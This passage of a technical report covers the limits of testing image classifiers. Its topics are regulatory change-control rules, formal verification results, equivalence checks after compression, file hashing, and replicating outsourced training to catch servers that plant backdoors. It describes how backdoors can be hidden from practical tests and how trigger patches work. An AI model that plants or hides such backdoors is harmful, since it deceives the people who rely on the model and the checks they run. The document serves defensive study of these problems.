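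Regrouping the counts to match the true total suggests that DeepInfer flagged 76% of the mistakes but also 49% of the correct answers. The counts for Prophecy, which learns rules from the network's activations, need the same correction. With it, Prophecy appears to have flagged 10% of mistakes and 1% of correct answers. After learning from a better balance of right and wrong answers, it appears to have flagged 73% of mistakes and 19% of correct answers. These corrected figures are only a likely reading of the published table.

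The most direct evidence on predicting which correct answers an update will break comes from language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared several possible warning signals across six updates. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, adding a measure of how far the update had changed the model's probabilities helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. Rane's results suggest that image classifiers vary too, since 8-bit conversion mostly changed uncertain answers in some networks but also changed many confident ones in others.

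### What regulators ask after a change

A manufacturer that updates a classifier in a medical device may need the regulator's approval again. In the United States, the manufacturer can avoid a new application for each significant change if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a predetermined change control plan, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

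According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that such guidance is not legally enforceable in itself.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which must meet strict requirements. Before such a system goes on sale, a conformity assessment has to show that it meets them. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under the definition, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a change is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

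The European Commission's *Recital 128*, a passage of the Act that explains its aims, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require reassessment. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43.4, in myctrl.tools' copy, has the same exception and requires the technical documentation to include these changes. Automatic adaptation could therefore alter a classifier's answers without a new assessment. (The Act takes effect in stages, so a rule may be law before manufacturers have to follow it.)

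Under both systems, the protection depends largely on which tests the manufacturer plans in advance. Suppose a company retrains the collapsed-lung classifier from the start of this section. The old version found 760 of the 800 collapsed lungs with a drain and 120 of the 200 without. The new one finds 784 with a drain and 106 without, so the total rises from 880 to 890. A plan that requires only that the overall detection rate not fall would allow the update.

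A plan that also requires a separate score for patients without a drain would show a fall from 60% to 53%. If the new version misses 20 of these cases that the old one found and finds 6 that the old one missed, McNemar's test gives a $z$ of −2.7, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

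## What can no amount of testing establish?

A test plan can require separate scores for sketches, for each skin type or for patients without a chest drain, but each score is evidence only about images like those in that test. A network might receive so many different images that no amount of testing can cover them all.

### How few images a test covers

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. That allows $256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, different images. A computer testing a trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{30}$.

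Nearly all of these images are meaningless static, and a classifier's answers to static seldom matter, but there are still far too many images that do matter to test them all. Changing each value in one photograph by at most two levels in either direction, which a person would hardly notice, gives up to $5^{3072}$, or about $10^{2147}$, versions of it. Even an engineer who suspected a backdoor and knew that the trigger was a 5 × 5 square of black and white pixels would have about 26 billion versions of each photograph to test, because the square has $2^{25}$ possible patterns and 28 × 28 possible positions.

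Testing a random sample of these images can put an upper limit on how often a network fails, for example by the rule of three. But that limit doesn't identify the images the network fails on, and it doesn't hold if someone chooses images to cause a failure.

One might hope that a network is smooth, meaning that similar images get similar scores, so that each correct answer also covers the images around it. Let $g$ be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival for a test image. Suppose that changing every pixel value by at most $r$ can change this lead by at most $Lr$. The answer is then certain to stay the same for any change smaller than

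$$r = \frac{g}{L}$$

A useful value for $L$ is hard to find. If each of 50 layers can at most double a difference, the simplest bound is $L = 2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. With a lead of 10, that guarantees the answer only for changes of up to $10^{-14}$. One level in an ordinary image is $1/255$, or about 0.004. Real networks are usually much smoother than this worst case, but a test score doesn't measure how smooth. Some of the fine-tuned networks described earlier were accurate on ordinary photographs but failed on most of them after changes of at most $1/255$.

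Even a very smooth network would need too many tests. Suppose each test guaranteed the answer for every image whose pixel values were all within 5% of the brightness range of the tested image's values. Each test would cover at most a tenth of the range for each of the 3,072 pixel values, so covering all possible images would take at least $10^{3072}$ tests. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, but nobody has a list of them.

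### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient program can find by testing, even with the original classifier for comparison. "Efficient" is a technical term that in practice includes any test an engineer could realistically run.

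They also proved that a backdoor can be hidden from detectors with full access to the weights and the training data, but only in simpler models built on random features, including some networks with a single hidden layer. The proof doesn't cover trained convolutional networks, so it doesn't rule out internal checks such as MIST, which found most of the backdoors in its experiments. The theorems concern deliberate sabotage. Nobody is trying to hide an accidental fault, although it can still be too rare for a test to find.

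### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification replaces separate tests with a mathematical proof about every image in a region. The usual property is local robustness. For a photograph $x$ with correct class $c$, the program tries to prove that

$$s_c(x') > s_k(x') \quad \text{for every } k \neq c \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i$$

where $s_k$ is the score for class $k$. At $\epsilon = 2/255$, a single proof settles all $10^{2147}$ versions of a 32 × 32 photograph.

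The program works out the range of values that each part of the network can take. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, in which the lead of the correct class is

$$g = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

Each max term lies between 0 and 1. These ranges alone don't prove that the answer is always right, because if both terms could be 1 at once, the lead would be −0.5 and the answer would be wrong. The program can then split the problem into two cases. When $x$ is positive, the second term is zero, and when $x$ is negative, the first term is zero. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the answer is always right.

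Better programs need fewer splits because they bound each term by a straight line in $x$ instead of a fixed number. Here the terms are at most $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. These bounds add up to 1 for every $x$, so the program can prove that the lead is at least 0.5 without any split.

In a large network, each max(0, x) step that could go either way may double the number of cases. A hundred such steps allow $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, combinations. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that finding a violation is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from these steps. A violation is easy to check once found, but every known method for finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. Good programs often avoid the worst case, but they are not guaranteed to finish in reasonable time.

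### What verification programs can handle

An annual competition compares these programs. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 report gives results for 13 programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows the best program's result on five sets of image problems.

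| Networks | Problems | Property proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| One ResNet, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Six networks trained to be robust | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Three traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The VGG-16 results show that size alone does not prevent a proof, since this convolutional network has 138 million weights and 150,528 input values. But some of the VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which made them much easier. The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems also entered the winning program. It had removed the problems that a simple method could solve, so those that remained were harder than average.

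Most of these properties concern tiny changes. In one set of problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier still recognizes an object in a room when the camera moves by 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Another set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several programs solved all 72 problems in this second set, but the proofs cover only the digits that the second network can generate.

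Ladner and colleagues also give results for convolutional networks trained to make such proofs possible. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy | Proved correct for the whole region | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
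| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Jordan's ordinary networks scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10, so an engineer who wants proofs like these currently has to accept many more mistakes on unaltered images.

The programs make errors. In 2026, eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported verdict. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. One program reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, while the next best reported 123. The team that proposed those problems had removed most images with violations, so a false "proved" would have been hard to catch. Ladner and colleagues want future programs to produce proofs that others can check.

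A proof may also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. For images very close to the boundary between two classes, rounding can make a real chip give an answer the proof rules out. The 2026 organizers fixed the software and hardware for checking violations, so the verdicts are repeatable but don't necessarily hold on other machines.

### What a proof about a region leaves open

A proof can cover far more images than any test, but someone has to define that set of images mathematically. This is easy for all images within 2/255 of a given photograph, but nobody can write down limits on pixel values that describe every photograph of a backpack. In practice, engineers choose some photographs and prove a property for the images around each one, so the proofs don't cover kinds of images the engineers left out.

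Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness. A network trained without backpacks might call one a mailbag, and a program might prove that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the region.

Verification could in principle help with the 5 × 5 trigger. For each photograph, one proof for each of the 784 positions would replace the 26 billion tests and also cover coloured patterns. But a proof exists only if no pattern in that position changes the answer, and many normal networks don't meet that condition.

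### Proving that an update changed little

After compressing or fine-tuning a network, an engineer can try to prove that the new network stays close to the old one. This proof, called equivalence verification, doesn't require anyone to define the correct answer. One of its two common versions requires every score to differ by less than a chosen amount for all images in a region, and the other requires the two networks to give the same answer. Teuber and colleagues proved that the same-answer version is as hard as ordinary verification in the worst case.

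Analysing the two networks separately gives poor bounds. Suppose compression changes a weight from 2.00 to 2.01 and the input lies between 0 and 1. The old output lies between 0 and 2 and the new one between 0 and 2.01, so from these ranges alone the outputs could differ by as much as 2.01. But both networks receive the same input, so the real difference is at most 0.01. Differential verification therefore tracks the difference itself through the layers. If $h$ is the old network's input to a layer, $\delta$ the difference that earlier layers have built up, and $W$ and $W'$ the old and new weights, the next difference (leaving out the biases) is

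$$\delta_{\text{next}} = (W - W')\,h + W'\,\delta$$

The first term comes from the changed weights in this layer and the second from changes in earlier layers. If the two networks are identical, both terms are zero in every layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses this case to show that the method can prove exact equivalence.

On pruned networks for handwritten digits, Teuber and colleagues' program proved that the scores stayed close in 352 cases. The general-purpose α,β-CROWN proved this in only 175, although it found more violations, 110 compared with 62.

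Proving that the answers match is harder. If the old network's top two scores are almost equal, even a tiny change can reverse them. Teuber and colleagues note that pruning always changes some behaviour, so two networks will rarely give identical answers over a large region. They suggest requiring agreement only where the old network was confident. If it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, that class led every other by at least

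$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

If the program proves that every lead changes by less than 2.2 within the region, all such answers stay the same. This guarantee would be useful after 8-bit conversion, which can change even confident answers. But Teuber and colleagues tested this version on classifiers of particle collisions, not images.

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way. The paper points out that a strict proof fails whether the compressed network deviates on 0.5% of inputs or on 10%. Its method instead guarantees that the scores stay close on at least a chosen share of the region. In one test, the researchers pruned 5% of a CIFAR-10 network and let 30 pixels vary. A strict proof worked for changes of up to 0.31 of the brightness range, and a guarantee for 99.99% of the region extended this to 0.37. The 99.99% refers to random settings of the 30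 pixels, so the remaining 0.01% could include the pattern an attacker would use.

The network in that test had five fully connected layers and no convolutions. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to save work by reusing parts of the original network's proof for the compressed version. This worked better for reduced precision than for pruning, and overall performance may be unsatisfactory, according to the paper. None of these studies proves equivalence for anything like a ResNet-50 on full-size photographs. Such a proof would show only that the new network behaves like the old one, including its mistakes.

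### Checking that the file is the same

An engineer can also check how a network was made or stored instead of examining its answers. The simplest such check is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file (256 bits long for SHA-256). Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash.

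If the developer records a hash of the model file after testing, anyone can recompute it later to see whether the file has changed. This takes seconds and detects even a single altered weight, which a test would almost certainly miss. The recorded hash has to come from a trusted source, since someone who can replace both the file and the hash can defeat the check. The file must also include batch normalization's stored averages, or changes to them will go undetected.

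A different hash doesn't show whether any answers have changed. Consistently reordering the filters, for example, changes the hash but none of the answers. A network that adapts during use gets a new hash after every update.

A matching hash means that earlier test results still apply to this file, at least on the same kind of machine and with the same software. It is not evidence that the network was sound to begin with, because an exact copy of a file with a backdoor has the same backdoor.

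### Repeating the training

A client can check whether a supplier trained a network as stated by having someone else repeat the training. If every computation is reproducible, the two results should match bit for bit. Otherwise they will differ even when both parties are honest, because a rounding error early in training can change about a tenth of the final answers.

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, deal with this by repeating short stretches of training. Their method is for a client who rents computers from several cloud providers and suspects that some may plant backdoors:

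1. One main server does the whole training run in short stretches and returns the weights after each.
2. For some randomly chosen stretches, the client sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other servers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned networks behaves.
4. The client looks for the most tightly grouped set of differences, which should come from pairs of honest servers.
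5. A statistical test checks whether the main server's differences from enough of the others fit that group.

Ordinary variation stays small because all the servers start from the same weights and train only briefly, for about five of the 200 epochs at a time in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The honest servers also show how much variation is normal, so the client doesn't have to guess a threshold for the differences.

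The client compares the networks' behaviour rather than their weights because a dishonest server can add a backdoor using very small training steps, which keep its weights close to an honest server's. The main measure, Zest, records how each network's output changes when parts of some reference images are hidden. It then fits simple models of which parts of each image affect each network's output, and compares these models between networks.

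Jia and colleagues used 16 servers, eight honest and eight planting different backdoors. That gives 120 pairs of networks, 28 of them from two honest servers. Over 15 runs with different settings, 239 of the method's 240 judgments about servers were correct. The one mistake was a false alarm about an honest server. At a 1% significance level, chance would produce about one false alarm in the 120 judgments about honest servers.

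The method also withstood attackers who knew how it worked and tried to make their networks behave like honest ones on the reference images. It worked less well when the client used a learning rate ten times higher, because the honest networks differed too much from one another. The main statistical test needed about six honest servers for an accuracy above 95%. The method assumes that dishonest servers don't cooperate, because several servers with the same backdoor could form a tight group of their own.

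Checking only some stretches of training saves money but can miss an attack. The CIFAR-10 run had 45 stretches. If an attacker needs only one of them and the client repeats nine at random, the client has a 20% chance of checking that one. With 16 servers, those nine checks cost as much as three extra full training runs. The actual risk may be lower because later training often weakens a backdoor planted early.

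The result applies only to the part of training the client checked. In some experiments, the starting network already had a backdoor, and the method correctly cleared the servers that honestly continued its training. An engineer who saw only that result could wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

Cryptographic proofs of correct training could remove the need to repeat the training, but Jia and colleagues consider them far too computationally demanding for deep networks at present. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such a proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the program. It would also be much less useful to a client who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the network.

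Neither repeating the training nor proving that it was done correctly shows that the agreed procedure was a good one. If the client's data contain no backpacks, every honest server will return a network that cannot recognize them, and that network will pass the check.
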